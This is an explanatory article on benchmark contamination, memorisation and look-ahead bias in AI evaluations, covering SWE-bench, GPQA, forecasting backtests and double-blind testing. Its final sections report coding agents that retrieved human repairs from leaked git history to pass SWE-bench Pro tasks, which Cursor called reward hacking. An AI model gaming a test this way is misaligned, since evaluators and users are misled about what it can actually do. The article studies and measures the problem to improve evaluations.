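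Suppose a model answered 100 original questions correctly. On the rewritten versions, it answers 88 correctly, repeats the original answer on 7, and gives a different wrong answer on 5. The 7 repeated answers are direct evidence of recall. The other 5 errors may mean that the model had relied on memory and could not solve those questions without it, or only that the new numbers were harder.

The test's format also affects how many errors match the old answer by chance. If the questions are multiple choice with four options, and the old answer is still among them, a model guessing among the wrong options will pick it a third of the time, so four of those 12 errors would match.

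An answer can also stay the same because the question still contains a clue to it. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) studied benchmarks in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Models still scored well after edits removed words that a human reader would need. The results suggested that the models used shortcuts rather than memory, since much of one benchmark, MNLI, can be solved from cues in the remaining text.

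*ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the changes by reversing mathematics problems. Its software hides one number in a problem, states the original answer as a fact, and makes the hidden number the new answer. The pencil problem would become: "Some boxes of 8 pencils hold 96 pencils in total. How many boxes are there?" The answer is the hidden number, 12, so the software doesn't have to solve the new problem to get it. A second step checks that the new problem has a single answer and does not give it away.

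Models sometimes gave the original answer to these problems. This is weaker evidence of recall than in the 13-box version, because the number 96 now appears in the question and a model could copy it by mistake.

The reversed problems also differed in difficulty from the originals. On 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Llama 3.2-3B solved none of the originals but 13.2% of the reversed ones, and Gemma 3-27B rose from 16.4% to 43.6%. Subtracting the reversed score from the original to measure memorisation would therefore give a negative result for both models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that low starting scores and the small number of problems partly explain the increases.

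### Replacing every name and number

Tighidet and colleagues took more care to keep the structure of their questions fixed. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing the people, places, dates and quantities with invented ones. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if an article mentioned 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers also had to add up. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the first drafts, and human reviewers corrected almost half of the questions and answers.

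All nine models tested did significantly worse on the fictitious versions when the questions required reasoning and the answer changed with the details. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 points. Some other questions kept the same answer, although the article around it was fictitious. These are the changes for three of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
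|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −8.1 | −3.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | −7.8 | −6.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −7.0 | −3.3 |

The right-hand column shows three drops, two of them statistically significant. If the models had only been reciting stored answers, their scores there should not have dropped, because those answers were still correct. When models failed on a fictitious version, they rarely gave the answer from the real article. Familiar material evidently helps a model in some way other than supplying the answer. Part of the effect may come from how well models read the text, since OLMo-3-7B-Think lost 9.3 points even on questions whose answers appear in it word for word.

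The researchers wrote the questions themselves, so the models knew the subject matter beforehand but had not seen the test. Their result suggests that when replacing the names in a leaked benchmark lowers a model's score, the leak may not explain the whole drop.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers select 500 real software faults from an earlier benchmark. On 23 February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination, and investigates them separately. The distinction matters because faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct work, while contamination raises them by giving a model credit for solutions it remembered.

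To look for faulty tests, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious problems in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the task never stated. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair that used any other name would fail.
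- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other faults that the original programmer had repaired at the same time.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

That makes 82 faulty tasks. If no model could solve those honestly and every other task were sound, the highest honest score on the whole benchmark would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

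To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task. GPT-5 had the task description, the tests and the original human-written fix. It could vary its prompts and approach over 15 turns, while a judging model rated how much task-specific information the other models revealed. Another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away the details in the strongest cases, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

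The three published examples differ in how strongly they suggest remembered answers. Gemini received only a task's identifier and produced the task's description and the repair, including the exact new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers. GPT-5.2 received part of a description that mentioned a missing username and produced the exact new line of code, which also checks for a missing password. Claude named the right file and method and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. But the repair consisted of deleting those lines, so they were in the public software before the repair. Claude could have learned them from any older copy of the file, and an agent working on the task would have seen them legitimately.

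Reciting a repair under persistent questioning proves that a model has seen it, but not that the model needed it, since a one-line repair may be easy to write from scratch. Faulty tests give better evidence of dependence. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not call for. The model mentioned in its written reasoning that this parameter was added in about version 4.1 of the software, which a programmer at the time could not have known.

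Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. That figure only roughly indicates how much GPT-5.2 gained from memory, because a model can sometimes guess a conventional name and may have remembered solutions to ordinary tasks. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but doesn't say by how much.

### The replacement fails too

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro, and no model reproduced a complete repair. Models initially scored lower on Pro, but that gap cannot show how much remembered answers raised scores on Verified, because the benchmarks also differ in difficulty. Pro is harder by design, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, while Verified has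 500 tasks, all in Python.

OpenAI reported in a later audit that the best score on Pro's public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It is impossible to tell from the rise alone how much came from better programming and how much from memory. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after finding that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish the task-by-task verdicts from either audit, so outsiders cannot recalculate scores without the bad tasks. He wants every leaderboard to report a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. That would help, but if the cleaner tasks were harder, the gap between the two scores would again reflect both remembered answers and the difference in difficulty.

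### A science exam in the training data

A German research consortium developed Soofi S, a German and English language model, and published much of its training data. One dataset, QA-base, was supposed to contain rephrased practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks. In July 2026 the consortium disclosed that it also contained rephrased questions from the test set of GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, in English and in machine-translated German. Some came from GPQA Diamond, the part on which developers most often report scores. The Decoder (2026), a technology news site, reported the disclosure on 24 July.

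*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), the developers' report, confirms the incident and explains the cause. GPQA has no practice questions. Its creators published the whole exam as one file, which carries the default label "train" on Hugging Face, the website that hosts it. The consortium's software chose files by label, so it collected the exam. A wider check found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model.

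Nobody had noticed the contamination from the scores. During the late stage of training that included QA-base, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the contaminated data was added. This 11.1-point gain did not stand out because scores also rose by 9.0 points on MMLU's science questions and by 18.3 on the programming test HumanEval.

Outside readers found the questions by looking through the published dataset. If the consortium had kept its data secret, as many developers do, the score would probably still be accepted.

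It is still unknown how many of the 11.1 points came from the leaked questions. Subtracting the 9.0-point rise in MMLU science would leave about 2 points, but there is no reason to expect the two tests to have improved equally. Repeating that stage of training without the leaked questions would give the best answer, but it would be very expensive. Droste and colleagues instead withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for all the models they had compared.

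Their software now also takes only training files on a list checked against each benchmark's original publication, and they search the final mixture for runs of words shared with the benchmarks. The list addresses the actual mistake, whereas the search alone might have missed the rephrased questions.

### Do private tests last longer?

A benchmark's creators can avoid this kind of accident by never publishing the questions. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, looked at whether this keeps benchmarks useful for longer. They call a benchmark *saturated* when its scores no longer distinguish the best models and those models are near the highest level anyone has reached. Their index is

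saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference.

The saturation index is 1 if the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which counts as high. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. A benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

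This is weak evidence about private tests, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 7% to 93%. The index also depends on a debatable choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who calculate the standard error as if a test of 10,000 questions had only 100, to stop very large tests from dominating. Top scores of 92% and 90% on such a test give an index of 0.78, or high saturation, although the two models would be almost five standard errors apart under the usual formula.

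The study also did not measure contamination. If every leading model correctly answers 95% of a private test without having seen the answers, the test is saturated but not contaminated. A badly contaminated public test may not be saturated if some models have seen more of it than others. The finding suggests that keeping a test secret won't stop it from becoming too easy or from being too small to separate good models, but it doesn't show whether secrecy keeps remembered answers out of the score.

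Private tests that developers run on their own models have a different weakness. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's internal programming test, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. OpenAI disclosed nothing about what the test contains or how it checked the tasks, so nobody outside the company can judge the result.

### Keeping the questions from the developer

Most leading models run only on their developers' computers, so an outside evaluator with private questions must send the questions there, where they might end up in the next model's training data. Contracts and promises not to keep records reduce this risk, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to follow them. The developer could hand over the model instead, but it would then risk losing a valuable secret.

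On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a trial by Google DeepMind and several partners that was meant to protect both sides. The evaluators included AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the method, which has four main steps:

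1. One party rents a computer with a *secure enclave*, hardware that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it.
2. The enclave issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and both parties check that this is the software they agreed to.
3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections. The enclave runs only code that both have approved.
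4. The enclave releases the results to whichever party the two have chosen, and then shuts down.

AVERI used the system to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts are designed to draw out harmful responses on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and they came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. A developer that obtained them could train a model to refuse those particular requests without making it safer in general. According to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

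The protection was incomplete. Google kept some of its code for running the model secret, so AVERI could not rule out that this code would send the prompts out. AVERI knew this when it accepted the arrangement. The enclave also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint. Enclaves are supposed to protect users from the cloud provider, but here the provider was also the company whose model was being tested.

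The pilot also doesn't show what Gemini had learned before the test. It blocks one way for prompts to get from this evaluation into later training, so it is most useful when the evaluator uses the same prompts again. If the protection holds, reserve prompts are still fresh after the test, and an evaluator could run them alongside the benchmark's published prompts on successive models to see whether a gap in scores develops. Trask and colleagues say that computing costs are no longer the main obstacle to doing this regularly. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and reviewing each other's code.

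## Can a model be tested on forecasting events that have already happened?

Evaluators can test a model on answers it has not seen by keeping the questions secret or by asking about events that have not happened yet. Forecasting is therefore a clear test of reasoning under uncertainty, and even an excellent honest forecaster will often be wrong about questions that divide well-informed people.

Waiting to see whether a forecast was right can take months or years, so researchers often use *backtesting*. They choose a past date, ask the model to forecast as if from that date, and score it immediately against what happened. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that such scores are hard to trust because information from after the chosen date can reach the model in many ways. When a forecast draws on this information, the resulting distortion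 is called *look-ahead bias*.

An evaluator cannot detect this bias with a hidden-state replacement test, because nobody can rerun history with a different outcome. Comparing the model's score with the score ceiling doesn't work either, because nobody knows how predictable the events were.

### What a few remembered outcomes are worth

Most forecasting studies use the *Brier score*. If a model gives an event the probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

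Brier score = (p − y)²,

averaged over all the questions. Lower is better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a mediocre forecaster answers 30 yes-or-no questions. It always gives 60% to the outcome it thinks more likely, and is right 18 times. Its score is (18 × 0.16 + 12 × 0.36)/30 = 0.24. A good forecaster gives 80% each time, is right 24 times, and scores 0.16. The table shows what happens if the mediocre forecaster remembers ten of the outcomes.

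| What the mediocre forecaster remembers | Brier score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.24 |
| ten typical outcomes, vaguely | 0.18 |
| ten typical outcomes, with certainty | 0.16 |
| ten outcomes it would have got wrong, with certainty | 0.12 |

Ten remembered outcomes are enough to match the good forecaster. In the second row, each memory moves the forecast only halfway to the truth but still brings three quarters of the full benefit, because halving an error divides its square by four. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive this result in general form in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They also point out that memory helps most with surprising outcomes, as in the last row, so the share of outcomes a model remembers doesn't show how much memory has improved its score.

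### Outcomes learned in training

A model can learn an event's outcome by training on news reports written afterward, even if it never sees the test question. Searching the training data for copies of the test questions would not reveal this.

In July 2020 the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next trading day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its stock-market symbol and the date, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If the same model reads the original headline and predicts a rise, its success is little evidence that it can judge company news.

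Developers usually publish a *training cutoff*, the date a model's training data ends, but Paleka and colleagues warn that this date is only approximate. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o. When the researchers told the model that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. It may have guessed, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit on what it could know, provided the developer doesn't add newer facts to the instructions that accompany each conversation.

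### Search results from after the chosen date

Many forecasting systems search the web. In a backtest, researchers usually tell the search engine to return only pages from before the chosen date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. They limited each search to pages dated up to the day the question opened, and collected about 39,000 pages through Google and 34,000 through DuckDuckGo. A language model then graded each page for information from after that day. In a sample of 134 pages, its grades matched those of human reviewers 76% of the time.

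| Questions with at least one page containing | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| major later information | 71% | 81% |
| the answer itself | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since publication. For a question about North Korean missile launches, with a cutoff in 2021, Google returned a database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text was harmless, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023, so checking that date would not have caught the problem. Omissions can also reveal information. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 listed no war, so a reader could infer that none had broken out by 2024.

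El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. The model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no search, and 0.108 with only the pages that contained major leaks. The effect is probably smaller in an ordinary backtest, because not every question has such a page and the leaks are mixed with many clean results.

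*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compared more realistic conditions. Four models answered 300 questions without search, with date-filtered search, and with date-filtered search whose results a second model screened for later information. GLM-5 scored 45.5 out of 100 without search, 72.5 with the date filter alone and 56.1 with screening added. Removing the screening raised the four models' scores by 12.7 to 16.4 points. In the main benchmark, only 11 points separated the best and worst of 27 model configurations. Some of the increase without screening must come from legitimate evidence, because the screening discarded more than half of the results, including schedules and speculation published in advance.

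In a separate check, 137 of 10,000 screened results (1.37%) still contained later facts. Each forecast can use several results. If each used eight screened results and the leaks were spread at random, about one forecast in ten would include a leak.

Screening individual pages also misses leaks in how the search engine ranks them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. The ranking reflects later interest even though the pages may be old. A safer backtest would search a collection of pages saved before the events, with a simple ranking method that uses no later information.

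### Questions that give away the answer

The choice of questions can reveal outcomes even to a model with no search and no memory of the events. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a researcher includes this question in a backtest in 2025, the answer must be no. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a "yes" could not yet have been confirmed and the researcher would have had to leave the question out.

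Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had this flaw, and at least 10% in another. A model can exploit the flaw only if it realises that it is being backtested. Test designers can avoid the flaw by including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Questions written from news reports after the events have a different bias, because newspapers cover what happened far more often than what didn't. In one such dataset, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in the questions.

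### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

If remembering outcomes improves a model's score, the model should score worse on events after its training cutoff. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on 477 Metaculus questions, of which 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest. The models averaged a Brier score of 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

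Li and colleagues also told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, but 52% of the gap remained. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics, perhaps because models train on so much text about elections and wars. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem. The three models trained specifically to reason avoided mentioning later facts in 98.8% of cases, but their remaining gap was larger, at 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the other six models.

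A gap like this might arise because the later questions are harder. A forecaster who knows an event's true probability can expect a Brier score of 0.25 if that probability is 50%, but 0.0475 if it is 5%. If half of the earlier events had a 50% chance and half had a 5% chance, while all the later ones had a 50% chance, this forecaster's average would worsen from about 0.15 to 0.25 without any leak. To check for this, Li and colleagues looked at the Metaculus community's forecasts from the first two weeks of each question. These scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so difficulty seems to explain less than a tenth of the models' gap.

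However, the human comparison cannot rule out outdated knowledge. People keep reading the news, while a model without search knows less about the current situation the further a question lies beyond its cutoff. It may not know who is standing in an election, for example. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have learned the outcomes in training. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, by up to 0.061 relative to the human crowd. A simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly flagged all four.

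Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can never distinguish a model's memory of outcomes from more up-to-date knowledge. A score that stays steady between the earlier and later periods doesn't rule out memory either, because remembered outcomes may be offsetting harder questions in the earlier period.

### Looking for a sudden change

A model may do better on events before its training cutoff because it remembers the outcomes or because its general knowledge is more current for that period. Knowledge goes out of date gradually, but memory of outcomes should end abruptly at the cutoff. An evaluator can therefore separate the two effects by comparing the model's accuracy on questions from just before and just after the cutoff, then subtracting any change in a control model whose cutoff is not near that date.

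Zhang and Stadie tested this method on two copies of a Qwen model. They trained both on the same background text and on news-style articles about 988 forecasting questions, but only one copy's articles stated the outcomes. The number of articles per question varied at random from zero to 64. On questions with one article, the copy that was given the outcomes had a Brier score about 0.01 better than the other copy's. With 64 articles, its score was 0.063 better. The two copies did not differ significantly on questions with no articles.

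The leaky copy's performance also dropped by 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, while the clean copy showed no significant drop. But memory had improved the leaky copy's scores by only 0.024 on average. Most of the articles reported that something had not happened, so the leaky copy began to favour "no" in general, which hurt its forecasts after the cutoff. A sudden drop can therefore be a sign of contamination but overstate how much the model gained from it.

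Among real models, GPT-5.5 gave the clearest signal. Its backtest advantage over two other OpenAI models, which had made their forecasts before the outcomes were known, fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). However, only 60 questions came from before that date. Against other companies' models, the drop was 0.034, which was not significant. Three other leading models showed no significant drop at their cutoffs, but this comparison could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.05 to 0.11.

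### Hiding names and testing recall

Researchers in finance have tried to stop models from relying on memory by removing company names and other identifying details. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) simulated trading based on GPT-3.5's reading of news headlines. Hiding the names increased profits in the period covered by the model's training, whereas it should have reduced them if memory had been the main influence. They attribute the increase to a *distraction effect*, in which the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of the news.

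Hiding names can also remove legitimate evidence, as *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) argues. For example, the same announcement may be a worse sign from a retailer close to bankruptcy than from a healthy one. A change in the score after anonymisation therefore doesn't measure only the model's memory of past events.

Gao and colleagues instead measure recall separately and test whether forecasts are better where recall is stronger. Their method has three steps:

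1. Ask the model to judge whether a headline is good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for a company's share price.
2. In a separate prompt without the headline, ask whether the price rose or fell on the next trading day, with "unknown" as a third option. *Recall* is the total probability the model gives to "up" and "down".
3. Estimate the equation below across all the headlines, adjusting for differences between companies and dates.

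next-day return = a + b × headline signal + c × recall + d × (headline signal × recall)

A positive d means the model's reading of a headline predicts returns better when the model seems to recall the day. Gao and colleagues used 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 and estimated b at 0.141 percentage points and d at 0.162. The reading was therefore associated with 0.141 points of return with no recall and 0.303 with full recall.

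A positive d could also arise because models probably remember days with heavy news coverage best, and headlines may matter more on those days anyway. A second result is more direct evidence of memory. Without being shown a headline, the model gave "up" or "down" answers that predicted returns, but only where recall was high.

Llama's training data ends in December 2023, and in 2024 its recall never exceeded one in 10,000. The interaction d was no longer significant, but recall varied so little that a significant result was very unlikely. The headline signal still predicted returns, so memory did not account for all of the model's skill.

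### Models trained only up to a given date

Researchers can prevent look-ahead bias by training a model only on text from before the forecast date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced two families of models trained this way, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. Wrongly dated documents can still get into the training data, so *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) checked ChronoGPT by asking it who won American presidential elections. The version whose training data ends at the end of 1999 correctly named Bill Clinton for 1992 and got all five later elections wrong. This test would expose a large leak, but five famous events cannot rule out smaller ones.

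Date-limited models can also show what a larger model could have guessed without memory. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether the US economy had grown at an annual rate above 2% in that quarter. They scored the models by AUC, which here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Random guessing scores 0.5, but the ChronoGPT version whose training data stops in 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards. It could not have known those results, so it presumably relied on general associations with dates. An evaluator who compared a modern model's score with chance would have mistaken such guesses for memory.

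The fairer comparison still showed evidence of memory, with six of seven modern models doing significantly better than ChronoGPT versions whose training ended too early to include the answers. But when the models read central-bank documents to help estimate current economic growth, Arunkumar and colleagues found no measurable benefit from that memory. Forecast errors differed by a few percent, and the data were only sufficient to reliably detect differences of at least about 9% to 13%.

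ChronoGPT has about 1.55 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model. Its backtest scores may be free of look-ahead bias, but they measure only how well a small model forecasts. Training a leading model from scratch for every historical date would be extremely expensive.

### Live forecasting

In live forecasting, the model answers before anybody knows the outcome, so it cannot use remembered results or later web pages. Metaculus runs live contests between professional forecasters and AI systems, which it calls bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

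| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| first quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest difference is far from significant, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports a similar result from ForecastBench, another live test, whose organisers found in July 2026 that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) makes the stronger claim that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. It is less clear how well AI can forecast the effect of one event on the chances of another. Given these results, a backtest score that matches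 the best humans is no longer suspicious in itself.

Live results also have weaknesses. Paleka and colleagues note that a bot may find the human crowd's current forecast online and copy it. This is a legitimate way to predict the event, but it makes a claim to match humans circular. They suggest measuring how much a system improves on the crowd instead. Luck can also affect many questions at once. If half the questions in a season depend on who wins an evenly balanced election, a bot that treats one candidate's victory as certain has an even chance of scoring very well. Testing over several separate periods makes such luck less likely to last.

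The main drawback of live testing is still the delay, since researchers must wait for new events to test each new model. The questions also change from season to season, so a higher score may reflect easier questions. Researchers can reduce these problems by keeping dated records of live forecasts. Later backtests can then be compared with forecasts made without knowledge of the outcomes, as was done for GPT-5.5.

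## How much does an agent's score fall when a leak is closed?

An evaluator can measure directly how much an agent depends on a leak by having the same agent attempt the same programming tasks with the leak open and with it closed. This is possible because the evaluator can rerun a programming task as often as the budget allows, whereas nobody can rerun an election to see how a forecaster would have done without knowing the result.

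### Running each task both ways

When the leak is closed, everything else has to stay the same, including the model version, the prompt, the time limit and the scoring. Results still vary by chance, so each task needs several runs with the leak open and several with it closed. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, averages four runs of each agent benchmark because faults in the test infrastructure can cause large swings in a single score.

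Suppose an agent attempts five tasks, five times each way.

| Task | Solved, channel open | Solved, channel closed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.8 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −0.2 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| E | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The average difference is 0.12, a fall of 12 points. If s is the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of tasks,

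standard error = s/√n = 0.39/√5 ≈ 0.17.

The 12-point fall is smaller than its standard error of 17 points, so these five tasks give very little evidence about the effect of closing the leak. With 500 tasks and the same spread, the standard error would be 1.7 points and a 12-point fall would be unmistakable. Pairing each task's two scores also reduces the standard error. Treating the two columns as results from unrelated sets of tasks would raise it to 27 points for the five tasks, because the large differences in difficulty between tasks would no longer cancel.

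### Removing the future from SWE-bench Pro

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories*, ran this experiment on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. Each task comes in a container, a self-contained copy of the software as it stood before a human programmer repaired it. The public containers can also include later git history, where an agent can find the repair with ordinary commands. Gupta and colleagues made a second set of containers with identical working files but with git history only up to the starting point. Agents had no internet access in either set.

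The last column of the table counts runs that displayed the exact change containing the human repair and went on to succeed.

| Model | Leak open | Leak closed | Fall in points | Displayed the repair and succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 | 4.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 | 4.32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 | 5.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.88 | 0.65% |
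| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.15% | 50.10% | 0.05 | 0.90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 | 0.21% |

Opus 4.6 beat the older Opus 4.5 by almost three points in the public containers, where the leak was open, but scored three points lower than Opus 4.5 when the leak was closed. Anyone who chose between them by their scores in the public containers would have picked the one that did worse without the leak.

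Gupta and colleagues give no uncertainty for the falls, but their other figures allow an estimate. They report how often one attempt at a task succeeds and how often at least one of two attempts does. If an agent solves a task with probability p, those rates are p and 2p − p². The difference is p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single run. For Opus 4.6 the two rates average 57.45% and 63.10%, so the average variance is 0.0565. Five runs of 731 tasks make 3,655 runs in each condition, and the standard error of the fall is

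√(2 × 0.0565/3,655) ≈ 0.0056, or 0.56 points,

if runs varied about as much with the leak closed. The fall for Opus 4.6 is about 12 times that size. The falls for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are about six times their own standard errors, while Gemini's small rise could easily be chance.

This calculation covers only luck on these particular tasks. A different set of 731 tasks might contain more or fewer useful leaks. The fall for Opus 4.6 would occur if the leak turned about 50 tasks from certain failures into certain successes. In that case, allowing for variation between task sets would raise the standard error to about 1.1 points.

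The cleaning might also have made the containers harder to work in. For example, it removed release tags, which some build tools read. Six of the 13 models in the main comparison had no successful run that displayed the repair, so they make a rough control group. Their scores fell by an average of 0.4 points, so the cleaning itself seems to have done little harm.

### Why the fall differs from the number of repairs displayed

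Opus 4.6 lost 6.87 points when the leak was closed, yet only 4.67% of its attempts displayed the repair and succeeded. Even if all of those successes depended on seeing the repair, 2.2 points would remain unexplained, about four times the standard error. The count deliberately includes only runs that used `git show` on one exact change. An agent could also find the repair by listing a file's full history, comparing its copy with a later branch, or reading a later change that contains the same lines. A message attached to a later change might reveal which file to repair without showing the repair. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat the count as a lower limit on exposure.

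GPT-5.4 shows the opposite pattern, with a fall of 3.32 points and a count of 5.33%. Runs that displayed the repair but would have succeeded without it must therefore account for at least two points of its score, give or take half a point for chance. In those runs, the agent may already have worked out the answer and looked at the history to check it.

A test by the coding-tool company Cursor suggests an even wider gap between how often a model uses a leak and how much its score depends on it. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that an automated audit of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro found that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the repair instead of deriving it. Cursor then sealed the history and restricted internet access. According to the technology site gmagazine, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If these figures describe the same runs,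 successes with retrieved repairs account for 55 points of the original score (0.63 × 87.1), but closing the leak lowered it by only 14, so about three quarters of those successes would have happened anyway. Discounting all of them would have given the model a score of 32%, less than half of what it achieved with the leak closed.

The effect can be larger in other models. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 21.48 points lower under a setup designed to prevent such shortcuts. Vaughan adds that copying a repair takes far fewer tokens than exploring, editing and testing, so a leak can make an agent look cheaper to run as well as more capable.

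### Offering the leak on purpose

If closing a channel doesn't lower an agent's score, the channel may be harmless, or the agent may not have looked there. An evaluator can find out which by directing the agent to the channel. Gupta and colleagues did this with four Qwen models by adding an instruction to read the history of every file before editing it and to search all branches for each function or variable named in the task.

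| Model | Usual prompt, leak open | Told to inspect history, leak open | Usual prompt, leak closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 64.51% | 43.39% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51.40% | 66.81% | 49.68% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.44% | 55.51% | 47.68% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 46.70% | 48.91% | 45.22% |

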